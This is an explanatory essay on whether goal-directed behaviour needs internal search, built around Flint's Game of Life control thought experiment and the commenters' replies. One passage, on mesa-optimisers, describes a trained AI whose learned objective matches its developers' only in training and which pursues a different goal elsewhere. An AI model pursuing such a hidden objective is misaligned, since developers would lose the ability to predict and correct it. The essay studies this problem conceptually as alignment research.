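# Whether goal-directed behaviour requires internal search or can be fixed in a system's initial configuration

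## What the question asks

Goal-directed behaviour tends to bring about a particular outcome even when circumstances vary. A thermostat holds a room near its set temperature, and a chess program wins games against opponents it has never played. Some goal-directed systems work out what to do while they run, by generating possible actions and comparing where each would lead. Others carry out a strategy that a designer, natural selection or a training process settled in advance. How much a system can achieve without searching matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Flint (2021) posed a concrete version of this question in *Agency in Conway’s Game of Life*, asking whether a small starting pattern could take control of a huge random grid in a simple mathematical world, and whether any pattern that did so would have to be an AI.

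### Three ways out of a maze

Suppose a robot has to leave a maze. Its builder can walk the maze first and give the robot a list of moves that leads to the exit: forward four squares, left, forward two, right, and so on. The robot follows the list and needs no sensors, but if someone moves a wall into its path, it drives into the wall. The list is a *stored strategy*, a set of responses that someone or something worked out before the system started and that the system carries out without comparing options. A stored strategy can have branches. A builder who expects any of a hundred mazes could store a hundred routes and mark each entrance to show the robot which one to use. The robot would still only be following what the builder had stored.

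A different builder gives the robot a touch sensor and a rule to keep a wall on its right. The robot turns right where the wall ends and left where something blocks it. This is a *feedback rule*, a fixed rule that turns current sensor readings into a correcting action, as a thermostat does. The robot stores no route. It will find its way out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, including mazes its builder never saw, though it will enter many dead ends on the way. But if it starts beside a free-standing block of wall, it will circle that block until its battery runs out.

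The last robot has a map and a program that lists candidate routes, discards those that run into walls and adds up the length of each remaining one. The robot then drives the shortest. This is *internal search*, a process inside the running system that generates options, scores them against a goal and picks one. The map is a simple *world model*, meaning information inside the system that it can use to predict the effects of its actions. The robot finds a new route when given a new map, but if the map is wrong it may pick a route that goes through a wall, because the program checks routes only against the map.

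In an easy maze, all three robots might drive the same path, so an observer who saw only that run could not tell which robot was which.

### The Game of Life

Much of the debate takes place in a world simple enough that nobody can hide anything in it. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few possible states, with a rule that computes every cell's next state from its present state and the states of its neighbours. All the cells update at once. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and which Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced to the public. Its cells are squares, each either on or off, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Budd (2024), in *Maths in a minute*, gives the rules in their usual modern form:

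- An on cell with fewer than two on neighbours switches off.
- An on cell with two or three on neighbours stays on.
- An on cell with more than three on neighbours switches off.
- An off cell with exactly three on neighbours switches on.

Any other off cell stays off. Once somebody has chosen which cells are on at step zero (the *initial configuration*), the rules determine every later step, with no players or chance involved. Conway experimented for a long time before settling on these rules. According to Gardner, he wanted some simple patterns to change for a long while before dying out or settling down, and it to be hard to prove that any pattern would grow for ever.

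The *glider*, a pattern of five on cells, shows what the rules can do. Here it is over four steps, with O for on and a dot for off:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.O..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..O.      O.O.      ..O.      .O..      ..O.
OOO.      .OO.      O.O.      ..OO      ...O
....      .O..      .OO.      .OO.      .OOO
```

In the first step, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the bottom row switch off because each has only one on neighbour. The other three on cells have two or three on neighbours each and stay on. Two off cells, one at the left of the second row and one just below the middle of the three-cell row, have exactly three on neighbours and switch on. Each later step also switches two cells off and two on, and at step 4 the original shape is back, one square further down and one further right. The shape has moved, although the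 cells themselves cannot. LifeWiki's *Glider*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of Life enthusiasts, credits Richard Guy with spotting the first one in 1969 while Conway's group was tracking a different pattern by hand.

That other pattern, the R-pentomino, also has five cells but takes 1,103 steps to settle. By then, Gardner reports, it has sent out six gliders and left behind eight small square blocks, four blinkers (rows of three cells that flip between horizontal and vertical), four "beehives" and three other small stable shapes. Stable and oscillating remains like these, which random grids also settle into, are called *ash*. Robert Wainwright, an early enthusiast, filled a 120-by-120 square at random with a third of its cells on and watched for 450 steps. The density fell to one-sixth, and nobody knew at the time whether it would keep falling to zero. LifeWiki's *Soup* says that it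 instead levels off at about 0.0287, or roughly one cell in 35, for finite random fields that start with between a quarter and half of their cells on. It adds that an infinite field might end differently, because rare patterns that copy themselves could appear somewhere in it and survive.

Life can also hold a working computer. Gardner already saw that gliders could act as pulses, with a glider arriving at a given moment standing for 1 and its absence for 0. Two gliders that meet at the right angle and time destroy each other completely. A *glider gun*, a pattern that fires a glider every 30 steps, can therefore be set up to send its stream across the path of an incoming signal. The gun's gliders get through only where the signal has a gap, so the output is the signal with its 1s and 0s swapped, which is the logical operation NOT. With a few more such parts, one can build the rest of a computer.

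People have built working computers in the Game of Life. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* records that Paul Rendell completed a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, in 2010, and a version that didn't need an infinite starting pattern in 2011. In 2016 Nicolas Loizeau built an 8-bit computer from four kinds of part: a gun, a reflector, a duplicator and an "eater" that absorbs gliders. LifeWiki's *8-bit programmable computer* gives its size as 1,571,767 on cells in a rectangle of about 312,000 by 304,000. It handles eight variables and 13 instructions. A 32-bit processor followed in December 2024. These machines are delicate. Flint notes that switching off almost any on cell in one Life computer, built to add integers, would stop it working.

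### Fixing an answer and fixing a procedure

Since Life can run any program, it can run one that searches. A chess program on a computer like Rendell's could compare thousands of lines of play before each move. The cells at step zero would determine every comparison and every move. In a deterministic world, the initial configuration fixes everything that happens afterwards, including what an AI does.

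Life is deterministic, so if "fixed in the initial configuration" only means that later behaviour follows from the starting state, all behaviour in Life qualifies, including search, and the question is trivial. Determinism does not rule out describing structures in Life as agents, however. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Scientific American quotes on the game, thought Life demonstrated that deterministic rules can produce structures capable of "action" and "control".

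The dispute is about whether the starting state contains an answer or a procedure for finding answers. Two patterns in Conway's Game of Life could contain the same computer but differ in what its memory holds. In one, it holds the moves that lead out of a certain maze, and in the other, a program that reads a map, compares routes and outputs the best. The builder chose every cell of both patterns, but only the first has the route written in memory at step zero. The builder may not know the route the second will output, and finding it requires running the program or doing equivalent work by hand. If the map changes, the first computer still outputs the same moves, while the second outputs different ones that suit the new maze.

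The question concerns claims like the one a commenter named itaibn0 made in reply to Flint, that a good strategy could be hard-coded into the starting pattern with no "inner optimizer". The pattern would contain a strategy without any part of it searching for one.

A procedure need not be a search. In *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century*, Wolfram mentions patterns that enthusiasts have engineered in Life to generate the digits of π. Such a pattern computes the digits instead of storing them, so it is a procedure, but it can use ordinary arithmetic without comparing candidates for each digit. Whether a system has a fixed answer also depends on the question. The rule "keep a wall on your right" answers "how does one get out of mazes of this type?", and somebody worked it out before the robot was switched on. It does not answer "what is the way out of this maze?",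 because the route appears only when the robot applies the rule to the walls. So the feedback robot has a fixed answer to the first question and a procedure for answering the second, and people who disagree about such systems are sometimes considering different questions.

### What counts as an optimiser

Deciding whether a system searches requires a definition of search that does not depend on how impressive the system's behaviour looks. Most of this debate uses the definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under that definition, a system is an *optimiser* if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The space may consist of outputs, plans, policies or anything similar. The robot with the map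 meets this definition, but the robot with the list and the robot that follows walls do not.

The definition concerns a system's structure, whatever its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no algorithm of any kind. The optimiser in that story is the person who went through possible designs and picked one that held water. Hubinger and colleagues treat most living things in a similar way. A plant, on their account, merely carries out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand, whereas humans also run goal-directed search in their brains, which is how they come to do things entirely new from evolution's point of view, such as building computers. (They offer this as an analogy and say that they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.)

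A behavioural test would count every object as goal-directed, because for any object one can write an objective that scores 1 for whatever the object does and 0 for everything else. Even a bottle cap would get a perfect score. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger described the definition based on internal search as "very mechanistic" and mentioned, among the alternatives, Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having beliefs and desires wherever that helps to predict it.

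Alignment researchers care whether a system contains an optimiser because training might produce one even though the developers never meant to build a searching process. The objective of this *inner optimiser*, or "mesa-optimiser", might match the developers' objective only in the situations that training covered. In other situations, the optimiser would then competently pursue something else.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they are ultimately worried about systems that push the world in a coherent but unsafe direction. They acknowledge assuming that search is enough reason to expect coherent objectives, and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives. Whether search is necessary is close to the question in the title.

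A system that falls outside the definition can still compute, as a Life pattern that adds two numbers does, and it can also remember. In the early 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built two maze-solving machines from relays and switches at Bell Labs. Sugimoto's *Claude Shannon's Maze Solving Machine* describes how they solved five-by-five mazes by trial and error and then remembered the solution. On its first run, such a machine tries one passage after another in the maze itself, physically making each wrong turn. On the next run, it can follow the route it found, which no builder put there. Neither run, as described, requires the machine to compare routes internally.

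A system can have a world model and still not search. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a reply to the mesa-optimiser work, gives the example of a guided missile. The missile senses its target and may keep a simple model of where the target is, but it probably steers by explicit formulae without trying out alternatives, though Demski is not sure how real missiles do it. Demski calls this *control*, because the missile flies only one path and every correction affects the path it actually takes. A *selection* process can examine many options and discard all but the best. A chess program does both, since it examines a great many moves but has only one game to play.

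Demski does not claim a sharp boundary between the two, and one of the essay's arguments shows why it would be hard to draw. When options are very easy to evaluate, a system can check every one and take the best, which is pure search. As evaluation gets harder, the system can check fewer. When evaluation is prohibitively hard, it has to commit to a single option and make that one good by other means, which makes it purely a controller. A robot with time to compare just two routes before it sets off is somewhere in between, although it is already an optimiser by the 2019 definition.

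## The view that controlling a large world takes perception and reasoning

Flint's thought experiment uses a Game of Life grid with 10^30 rows and 10^30 columns. A designer chooses the state of every cell in a 10^20 by 10^20 square in the top-left corner, without seeing the other cells, which start at random. The grid then follows the usual rules for 10^60 steps, after which the whole grid should look as much as possible like a giant smiley face. The *control question* is whether any pattern in the corner can bring this about.

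The corner is large compared with what people have built in Life, since Nicolas Loizeau's 8-bit computer would fit into it about 10^29 times, but it makes up only one part in 10^20 of the grid. An influence in Life can spread by at most one cell per step, so crossing the grid takes at least 10^30 steps, and the designer has 10^60. A commenter called Gwern proposed drawing the face inside the corner and walling it off with stable patterns. Flint replied that the face had to fill the whole grid, because the closest real case would be building an AI in a single room on Earth and having it eventually rearrange the Milky Way.

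### Why an AI looks like the answer

Whatever leaves the corner will run into debris, which easily disrupts Life patterns. According to Flint, contact with a single stray on cell is enough to change a pattern's course quickly and drastically. Riley, a pattern searcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Math's Game of Life Reveals Long-Sought Repeating Patterns* (2024), builds repeating patterns in which stable pieces nudge an active part back to its original state. Riley calls them "incredibly fragile" and says that with one dot out of place "they usually just explode". According to the wiki page *Glider destruction*, nobody knew as of September 2023 whether any pattern could withstand a hit from a single glider regardless of where it struck.

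Life can run any program, but that does not help much here. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, note that, to their knowledge, all existing ways of running an unbounded computation in Life need the rest of the grid to be empty, or at least not to interfere. They also describe a repeating pattern that stays the same for ever if it fills an infinite grid. But if a finite number of its cells are changed, the damage spreads by one column per step, the fastest speed Life allows, and nothing can contain it.

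The designer cannot list moves for getting past particular pieces of debris, because nobody knows where the debris will be. Flint finds it remarkable that one strategy still seems plausible, which is to build an AI in the corner. It would collect information through sensors, form hypotheses about its surroundings and act to produce the face. Flint imagined a sensor as a fairly large structure that the AI fires into the unknown region and that sends back gliders depending on what it meets. The sensor could not read single cells, and it would disturb whatever it observed.

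*Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, a separate forum discussion, describes how this might work. The AI sends out a probe and waits for an echo. From the echo, or the lack of one, it updates the probability of each arrangement of debris, allowing for the changes the probe must have caused. It then works out another probe, and repeats the process until its estimate is good enough to choose probes that will remove the debris, including debris from the probing. The commenter who proposed this expected progress to be extremely slow at best. An AI that chose each probe by comparing the likely results of several would be doing internal search.

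Flint generalises from this case to the *AI hypothesis*: any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through "perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". The hypothesis covers every physics, including ours. Because it is conditional, it is trivially true of Life if no pattern can control the grid. Flint leaves open whether control is possible in Life, where an AI would have to sense, think and act while also moving, and a large machine can move only by rebuilding itself in a new place. A working AI in the corner would show that control is possible, but it would not establish the hypothesis, since something much simpler might work too.

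A supernova begins as one star and changes an enormous region without perceiving anything, so it would refute the hypothesis if mere impact counted as control. Flint therefore requires that the pattern be able to arrange matter and energy into any simple shape. No small adjustment to a star would make its debris form a smiley face, whereas a designer could give an AI a different target without changing the rest of the machine.

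Sensing might also be too slow to be useful. A participant in the forum discussion pointed out that objects in Life travel through empty space at no more than half the maximum speed, and that some very simple debris travels just as fast, so a pattern may not detect a threat until it arrives. Donald Hobson, commenting on Flint's essay, argued that if the surroundings change completely before the AI has finished reasoning, it can usefully reason only about Life in general, and the designer could have built those conclusions in from the start. Flint answered a similar worry by saying that signals in the brain are also far slower than light, yet people still learn a great deal by measuring many photons together. A random grid also soon settles into ash, which a pattern would have time to study. Speed would remain a problem when a probe set off a new explosion or released a stream of gliders.

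A different difficulty for the hypothesis is that the ash is calm and the designer knows a good deal about it. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in another comment that the rules and the way of filling the grid are both simple and known beforehand, so only the details are hidden. Kosoy would count a system as an AI if it could succeed even when it had to learn the rules or find patterns in the starting conditions. Kosoy suggested filling the grid less uniformly, for instance from the Solomonoff prior, a probability distribution that favours whatever a short program can generate, so that the grid could contain regularities the designer had not foreseen. In the uniformly random grid, one good method of clearing ash might work everywhere, which is the basis of itaibn0's reply that the starting pattern could contain the whole strategy.

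### Repairing the control question

As first stated, the control question has a trivial answer, which Richard Kennaway gave in the comments: no pattern in the corner can succeed against every possible filling of the rest of the grid. For any pattern, one possible filling is empty except for the opposite corner, which holds the same pattern turned through 180 degrees. The whole grid then looks the same upside down, and it stays that way at every later step because the rules treat all directions alike. A smiley face doesn't look the same upside down, so the grid can never become one.

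Charlie Steiner generalised the point by arguing that the rest of the grid might contain an equally capable agent trying to draw a frowning face, and that the two cannot both succeed. Steiner concluded that a controller, like a human, needs a special environment with low entropy (roughly, an orderly one).

Flint responded by requiring success only in most cases. The main text proposes a threshold of 99% of the possible fillings, while an appendix proposes 1%. A pattern that was usually destroyed in its first collisions, but became nearly unstoppable whenever it survived them, could pass at 1% but would fail at 99%.

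Either figure makes sense only if rivals are rare, and Oscar Cunningham, a commenter who knows Life well, offered a rough way to check. A particular pattern of *n* cells has a chance of 1 in 2^*n* of appearing at any given place in a random grid. A grid of *A* cells has about *A* places, so at least one copy is expected if *n* is less than log₂ *A*. For 10^60 cells, that limit is about 199 cells, or a square of about 14 by 14. Flint used the same reasoning to work out that an intelligent entity of a billion cells would be likely to appear by chance only in a grid of about 2^1,000,000,000 cells. The estimate counts copies of one particular design, so it would undercount rivals if a great many designs worked, and it might also do so because a small seed might grow into something larger. Still, a rival of any sophistication seems very unlikely at this scale.

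Some targets cannot be reached even with no rival in the grid. A *Garden of Eden* is a configuration that no earlier state leads to, so it can occur only at step zero. Beer (2022), in *Cultivating the Garden of Eden*, credits Roger Banks with finding the first one in Life in 1971, a block of 33 by 9 cells with 226 of them on. Beer used several years of computation to show that no 7-by-7 square is a Garden of Eden. 10-by-10 examples are known, and the sizes in between are unsettled. If the designer's smiley face contained such a block, no pattern could produce it exactly.

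A target with a predecessor may also be unreachable. Salo and Törmä proved that for every number *n*, some configuration can arise after *n* steps but not after *n* + 1. They also found a small patch that can be on the grid only if it was in the same place at every earlier step, so a controller could preserve that patch but not create it. For reasons like these, Flint requires only that the final state be close to the target.

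The last repair restricts which targets count. There are 2^(10^40) ways to set the corner and 2^(10^60) possible states of the whole grid. Once the random cells are in place, each setting of the corner leads to exactly one final state, so the designer can reach at most one state in 2^(10^60 − 10^40). Even if a tenth of the cells could be wrong, nearly all pictures would remain out of reach. Flint therefore also requires a target with low *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A giant smiley face qualifies, since a few lines of code can describe two dots and a curve at any size. A picture that specified each of the 10^60 cells independently would not fit in the corner, which holds only 10^40 bits.

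With these changes, it is an open question whether a small pattern can, in most random surroundings, produce something close to a simple picture the designer has chosen. Flint adds that the corner might have to be bigger, because Life machinery takes up so much space.

### Influence as a definition of AI

Flint suggests that, if the AI hypothesis is true, one might define AI by its influence, as a pattern that starts small and whose initial configuration significantly shapes a much larger region. The usual definitions rest on intelligence, which people typically measure by the actions a system takes in response to its observations. That requires knowing where the system ends and what counts as its input and output. A pattern spreading across a Life grid has no input or output devices and may have no clear edge, but its influence is well defined, although it may be hard to predict. Rohin Shah,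 drafting a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought this was a good way to get people to stop assuming that agents come with inputs and outputs.

Hobson pointed out that defining AI by its influence would exclude a very smart AI that did not want to affect the future much. Hobson also expected that something unintelligent could meet the definition by copying itself across the grid as bacteria do. If "AI" means a small pattern with large influence, the AI hypothesis is true by definition, and no discovery in Life could count against it. To be testable, the hypothesis needs an independent account of what makes perception and cognition "AI-like".

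### Bacteria and trees

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought that Flint's argument involved a "sleight of hand", because the randomness of the grid makes it as hard to keep an AI in working order as to draw a smiley face. Anyone who could build a stable AI there could probably also build a much simpler system that drew the face. Ngo added that the real world is full of strategies that need no intelligent controller. Trees and bacteria started out small and have radically reshaped the Earth, and he questioned whether they did so by AI-like perception, cognition and action.

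Flint agreed that the examples qualified. Trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs all start small and reshape large regions, and Flint saw no fundamental difference in kind between them in this respect. Flint contrasted them with rocks, armchairs, microwave ovens, the Mars rover Opportunity and the self-driving cars of the time, which do not do this. Ngo answered that the things Flint had grouped together differ in at least one important way, because some are intelligent and some are not, and that Flint was using "a highly nonstandard definition of AI". Flint replied that a robot able to gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium would pass as an AI at any mainstream robotics conference, even if it did nothing else.

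Another commenter, AprilSR, thought the supernova clause already solved the problem, since a controller has to be able to produce an arbitrary arrangement. This would have been a reasonable defence, because bacteria spread wherever conditions suit them, and nobody can set an ordinary bacterium to draw a face across a continent. Flint did not use that defence, and said instead that the name had almost been "the life hypothesis", with "life-like" in place of "AI-like". Flint conceded that this wording might be too vague, or circular if "life-like" just meant having an outsized physical impact.

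If bacteria count as having perception and cognition, Ngo's examples are no longer counterexamples to the AI hypothesis, but the hypothesis also loses most of what it seemed to imply about search. *Interactive Models in Synthetic Biology* gives minimal examples of regulation, including the signalling pathway that steers a bacterium by the chemicals around it and the *lac* operon, a set of genes for digesting lactose. In each, a dedicated mechanism reacts to a change by switching the cell's activity, without needing to list possible actions and compare where they lead. If that is enough perception and cognition, a pattern that took over the grid with a few fixed responses to debris would confirm the hypothesis, even though it never compared two plans.

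The word "cognition" can be used even more broadly. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* applies a theory from biology to the five-cell glider. The paper separates the disturbances that destroy the glider from those it survives, and maps its "cognitive domain" from its reactions to the second group. In that sense, almost any pattern that survives a collision has some cognition, and the hypothesis would exclude very little.

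Flint did not always use the broad reading. In reply to itaibn0, Flint allowed that a quite unintelligent pattern might control a Life grid, but doubted that anything in our universe could steer the future "without being intelligent". This is hard to reconcile with treating bacteria as the same kind of thing as AIs, unless bacteria are intelligent or do not really steer the future. Flint also said that intelligence was interesting because it can influence the future, and that if simpler machines could do the same, it would be better to study them.

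## The view that a strategy can be worked out in advance and built in

The commenter itaibn0, who thought the starting pattern needed no "inner optimizer", saw the giant smiley face as an ordinary engineering problem. Engineers often use a narrow form of control over a predictable system to gain finer control, as when they build a rocket that hits a specific target. The argument for treating Life in the same way has four steps:

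1. A random Life grid settles into debris that is nearly all stable or repeating. The debris is statistically the same everywhere, so it is highly predictable.
2. If a pattern can clear or manipulate this debris in a controlled way at all, a single strategy will work for the entire grid.
3. Finding that strategy may take a great deal of intelligence.
4. Once somebody has found it, they can write it into the starting pattern, which then needs no part that looks for strategies.

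The argument also assumes that no intelligence arises elsewhere in the grid.

itaibn0 did not claim to know that a pattern can clear the debris, though later experiments have made it look likelier. If the rules of Life make clearing impossible, an AI in the corner fails as well, and "no amount of reflection by our starting pattern" will help. JBlack, another commenter, strongly expected this outcome, while thinking it very likely that other cellular automata can support computers and are much less fragile.

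The argument leaves out a possibility between these two. Perhaps a pattern can remove every clump of ash, but each clump needs its own sequence of gliders and no formula gives the sequence. The pattern would then have to probe a clump, simulate one sequence after another and fire the first that worked. A designer could build in that routine as a single strategy for the entire grid, but it contains an internal search. The second step rules out search only if it means that the responses themselves are few or simple enough to store. itaibn0 said something close to this later in the exchange, describing the random Life environment as "very low variety" and needing only a small number of strategies. Whether that is true depends on the debris and on how many situations a stored strategy can cover.

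The commenter JenniferRM doubted that any general-purpose "cleaning ray" exists, but guessed that a ray might work if someone gave it "cheat codes" about the particular ash in its path. JenniferRM also guessed that a theorem like the second law of thermodynamics might determine how many bits of cheat code a given amount of ash requires. This would be a difficulty for a built-in strategy, because the designer never sees the ash and the machine would have to collect those bits itself. Alex Altair replied that Life, unlike our universe, is not reversible. Different states can lead to the same next state, so disorder can decrease across the whole grid. Altair considered this a good reason to think that an ash-clearing machine is possible.

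### What the pattern would be allowed to compute

itaibn0 conceded that the easiest design might well include computer-like patterns. They would keep track of how far the clearing had got, and each part would track its own location to determine its role in the final picture.

Tracking location takes little memory. Since 2^100 is slightly more than 10^30, a row or column number in Flint's grid fits into 100 bits. A machine could carry two 100-bit counters, update them whenever it moved, and use a formula for the face's two dots and curve to determine whether to leave something at its current position. Donald Hobson imagined a similar system, in which a kind of "wall glider" sweeps across the grid and destroys almost anything in its path. Crude self-replicators follow it, with hard-coded position tracking that turns them on or off to make the face.

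No part of such a machine compares alternative actions, so it is not an optimiser by the 2019 definition. It would still meet Flint's requirement that a controller be able to produce any simple shape, because the designer could change the shape by putting a different formula in its memory. But the concession also brings itaibn0 closer to Flint, because a pattern that senses debris, updates a record and responds according to that record could be said to have perception, cognition and action, at least in the broad sense that includes bacteria.

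### A bundle of programmed responses

The most detailed plan came from a commenter called Gurkenglas. It depends on a wall gadget, a structure that protects everything on one side from anything on the other, and a matching piece for corners. Walls would line the edges of the controlled region except at a gate, which can open and close. Gurkenglas thought a gate 100 cells wide ought to be enough, and would stack 10,000 of them in case something broke through one. The pattern would then follow a set routine:

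- Wait 10^40 steps for the chaos outside to settle.
- Send out ships that cover everything in gliders. This stirs up the debris again, but Gurkenglas expected it to leave less disorder in the long run.
- Repeat this 10^10 times, with the same wait in between.
- Use sensors on ships to tell apart the few types of object that remain, and dismantle each.
- Build the face on the empty grid.

The waiting takes 10^50 steps in total, one ten-billionth of the 10^60 available. Gurkenglas described all this as more like ordinary game AI, "a bundle of programmed responses", than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle almost any intellectual task.

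Nobody has shown that the wall can exist. In *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, one participant was "pretty sure" that an impermeable wall is impossible, though nobody had proved it. Barriers made of eaters absorb only a few kinds of collision, and a pattern has to take down its barrier to expand. Gurkenglas suggested moving the walls outwards after claiming each new area. According to Oscar Cunningham, the sensors pose a separate problem because a ship that hits something unexpected will create more chaos, which the pattern then has to clear up.

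These difficulties would affect an AI too, since it would also need protection and some way to sense its surroundings. That was why Ngo suspected that a much simpler system could draw the face. Flint objected that the software is surely what makes an AI in Life hard to build, since a general intelligence is hard to design anywhere. Flint's point seems to help Ngo's case, because a machine made of programmed responses does not need that software.

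Lionel Levine also believed that control was possible without AI, by means of "a certain kind of 'infectious Turing machine'". Levine began with an easier problem. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one square at a time according to a fixed table. A program on a small part of the tape can easily draw a large smiley face on the rest, even if an adversary chose what was there before, because the head can overwrite each square and the old symbols cannot damage it. In Life, the surroundings can damage the machine, and Levine thought the resulting errors made the problem harder.

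In *A reliable Turing machine*, Çapuni and Gács (2021) constructed a universal machine with one tape and proved that it can carry out arbitrarily large computations even though, at each step, it has a small, constant probability of entering the wrong state, writing the wrong symbol or moving the wrong way. The user must first encode the input with a simple code that depends on the input's size. So a machine can overcome continual faults by following a fixed table. The technique is familiar from work on reliable cellular automata.

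The result does not carry over directly to Life. Çapuni and Gács assume that faults are rare and independent, whereas a collision with debris can wreck a whole neighbourhood at once. They were also free to design the machine's table, while a builder in Life has to use parts that obey Conway's rules. The theorem still undercuts the general claim that surviving errors takes intelligence.

### Inner and outer intelligence

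Flint doubted that an even spread of debris made intelligence unnecessary. Matter and energy are also spread roughly evenly through our universe, but a small device that expanded and eventually rearranged it "would seem to require something like an AI". If an unintelligent pattern could do the equivalent in Life, Flint wanted to know what made our universe different.

In reply, itaibn0 distinguished two meanings of "requires intelligence". *Inner intelligence* is an object's own intelligence, shown by how it behaves in novel situations. *Outer intelligence* is the intelligence needed to create the object, shown by the ingenuity of its design. A robot that carries a list of moves for leaving a maze has almost no inner intelligence, even if the moves were very hard to work out. itaibn0 took the AI hypothesis to say that any controller must have inner intelligence, and answered that the Life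 problem might require a lot of outer intelligence but only a little inner intelligence. The difficulty of building a small device that rearranges the cosmos concerns outer intelligence, so it does not show that the device must be an AI.

Inner intelligence differs from internal search. itaibn0 judges inner intelligence by behaviour, while the 2019 definition of an optimiser is based on structure. A robot that keeps a wall on its right gets out of mazes its builder never saw, which shows a little inner intelligence but involves no search. A route planner does search, but with a bad map it may do worse than the robot. So even if controlling Life took very little inner intelligence, the design that needs the fewest resources might still include a crude search.

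The distinction explains why Kosoy wanted a harder test. A designer who knows the rules and how the grid was filled can do most of the thinking beforehand. If the designer lacks that knowledge, the pattern has to do the learning itself, which requires inner intelligence.

itaibn0 also thought that Flint's preference for studying simpler machines, if they could steer the future, ran together machines that are mathematically possible and machines that anyone could make. Some arrangement of matter that would take over our universe surely exists in the mathematical sense. It matters to our future only if some natural process produces such arrangements at a non-negligible rate, and if the design takes high outer intelligence, that process has to be intelligent. (itaibn0 counted natural selection as a form of intelligent design for this purpose.) A machine that nobody can find is not a "simpler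 avenue" to anything.

### Why our universe might be different

itaibn0's explanation of the difference was that our universe is uniform only at the largest scales. Below them it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and human intelligence is valuable because it can deal with the extreme diversity of such structures. A dense random Life grid, at any scale people can compute, has small sparks and ash, a uniform expanse when seen from far away, and nothing in between. A controller in Life would therefore meet the same few kinds of thing over and over.

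itaibn0 went further and expected that, if life is rare in our universe, controlling it would also take less inner intelligence than a human has. Flint disagreed, but neither of them described a machine that would do it, so this part of the exchange is a clash of expectations.

Other commenters thought the laws of physics mattered more than the surroundings. Flint replied to Gurkenglas that the plan seemed plausible for Life, where a pattern can act without collecting resources because nothing like energy is conserved. Paul Christiano pointed out that our physics is reversible, in addition to conserving energy. A process that drove most starting states towards one picture would have to merge them, and reversible laws never merge two states. The task is therefore impossible on average in a universe like ours, and a controller can succeed only if its environment is special, for example mostly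 empty.

A commenter named Ben pointed out that an AI or a human acting as a controller needs fuel, because bringing one part of the world into a known state scrambles another part. The controller can look for fuel in its surroundings, but it can usually use what it finds either as fuel or as canvas (the material it arranges), not both. Cunningham suggested Critters, a reversible cellular automaton, as a closer match to our physics, and noted that any self-replicator there would need a supply of food. Having to find fuel makes a controller's job harder, but it does not obviously make search necessary, since plants live on sunlight without comparing plans.

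### Whether rivals would appear by chance

All of this assumes that the random part of the grid produces no intelligence. For Flint's grid, Cunningham's rule limits the patterns likely to appear by chance to about 199 cells, or 14 by 14. Cunningham's comment gives 398 cells, or about 20 by 20, because it assumes an area of 10^120, as if each side of the grid had 10^60 cells. The difference hardly matters, because Cunningham thought that even the larger figure "almost certainly isn't enough area to do anything smart".

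A rival would also need to start in a mostly empty region. To protect an entity of a billion cells from gliders, Cunningham suggested a border a million cells thick, nearly empty apart from scattered blocks. This border would cover about four trillion cells, roughly 4,000 times the area of the entity, and almost all of them would have to happen to be off.

The assumption can fail on other grids. *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* began with a random board about 7.6 trillion cells on each side, where the rule allows for patterns of only about 85 cells. One participant would have been a little surprised to find an AI on a board that small. The questioner then switched to a board with vastly more cells than any in Flint's problem, and several participants expected it to be full of AIs. Density matters too. According to the same discussion, William Poundstone's book *The Recursive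 Universe* reports that Conway thought living patterns would emerge, spread and evolve in huge, nearly empty random fields, with perhaps one on cell in a billion. itaibn0's claim is about dense fields, like the grid in Flint's problem.

The arithmetic that rules out intelligent rivals also gives some reason to doubt that the debris has little variety. There are about 10^59 ways to fill a 14-by-14 square, so each should occur about ten times somewhere in the initial configuration of Flint's grid. A simulation of a trillion random cells is likely to include every possible pattern only for patches of up to about 40 cells, or roughly 6 by 6. The full grid would therefore contain an enormous number of small patterns that nobody has watched, and some might do something unusual. itaibn0 acknowledged that patterns much more common than life may make the environment more varied.

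A commenter called Measure suggested glider guns as a candidate, since they could restart the chaos in ash that had settled. Cunningham answered that this chaos would destroy most of the guns immediately, and that the stream of gliders from any survivor would eventually hit an eater and stop. A machine that cleared away the eater would suddenly have the gliders coming towards it. A designer who knows about this can build in a response, so the danger to a stored strategy comes from rare objects the designer never thought of.

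A rival also need not be intelligent. A participant in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* speculated that Life might contain robust expanding patterns far simpler than any agent, and that these would leave large, slow structures such as intelligent agents "hopelessly overwhelmed". Another participant mentioned the cyclic cellular automaton, a different grid world where self-spreading patterns called daemons emerge from random starts. Daemons spread their own pattern and cannot draw a chosen picture, so they would not settle the control question. If Life had similar patterns, the time an AI spent reasoning could seriously handicap it.

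### If the grid did contain intelligence

itaibn0 accepted that the argument changes if intelligent beings do arise. The starting pattern would have to overpower every one of them, which would "reasonably require it to be intelligent itself". But itaibn0 thought that most of the intelligence would then come from the environment. Anyone trying to predict what such a grid produces would already need the idea of intelligence, before asking how to control it, and the controller would need to be only marginally more intelligent than its rivals.

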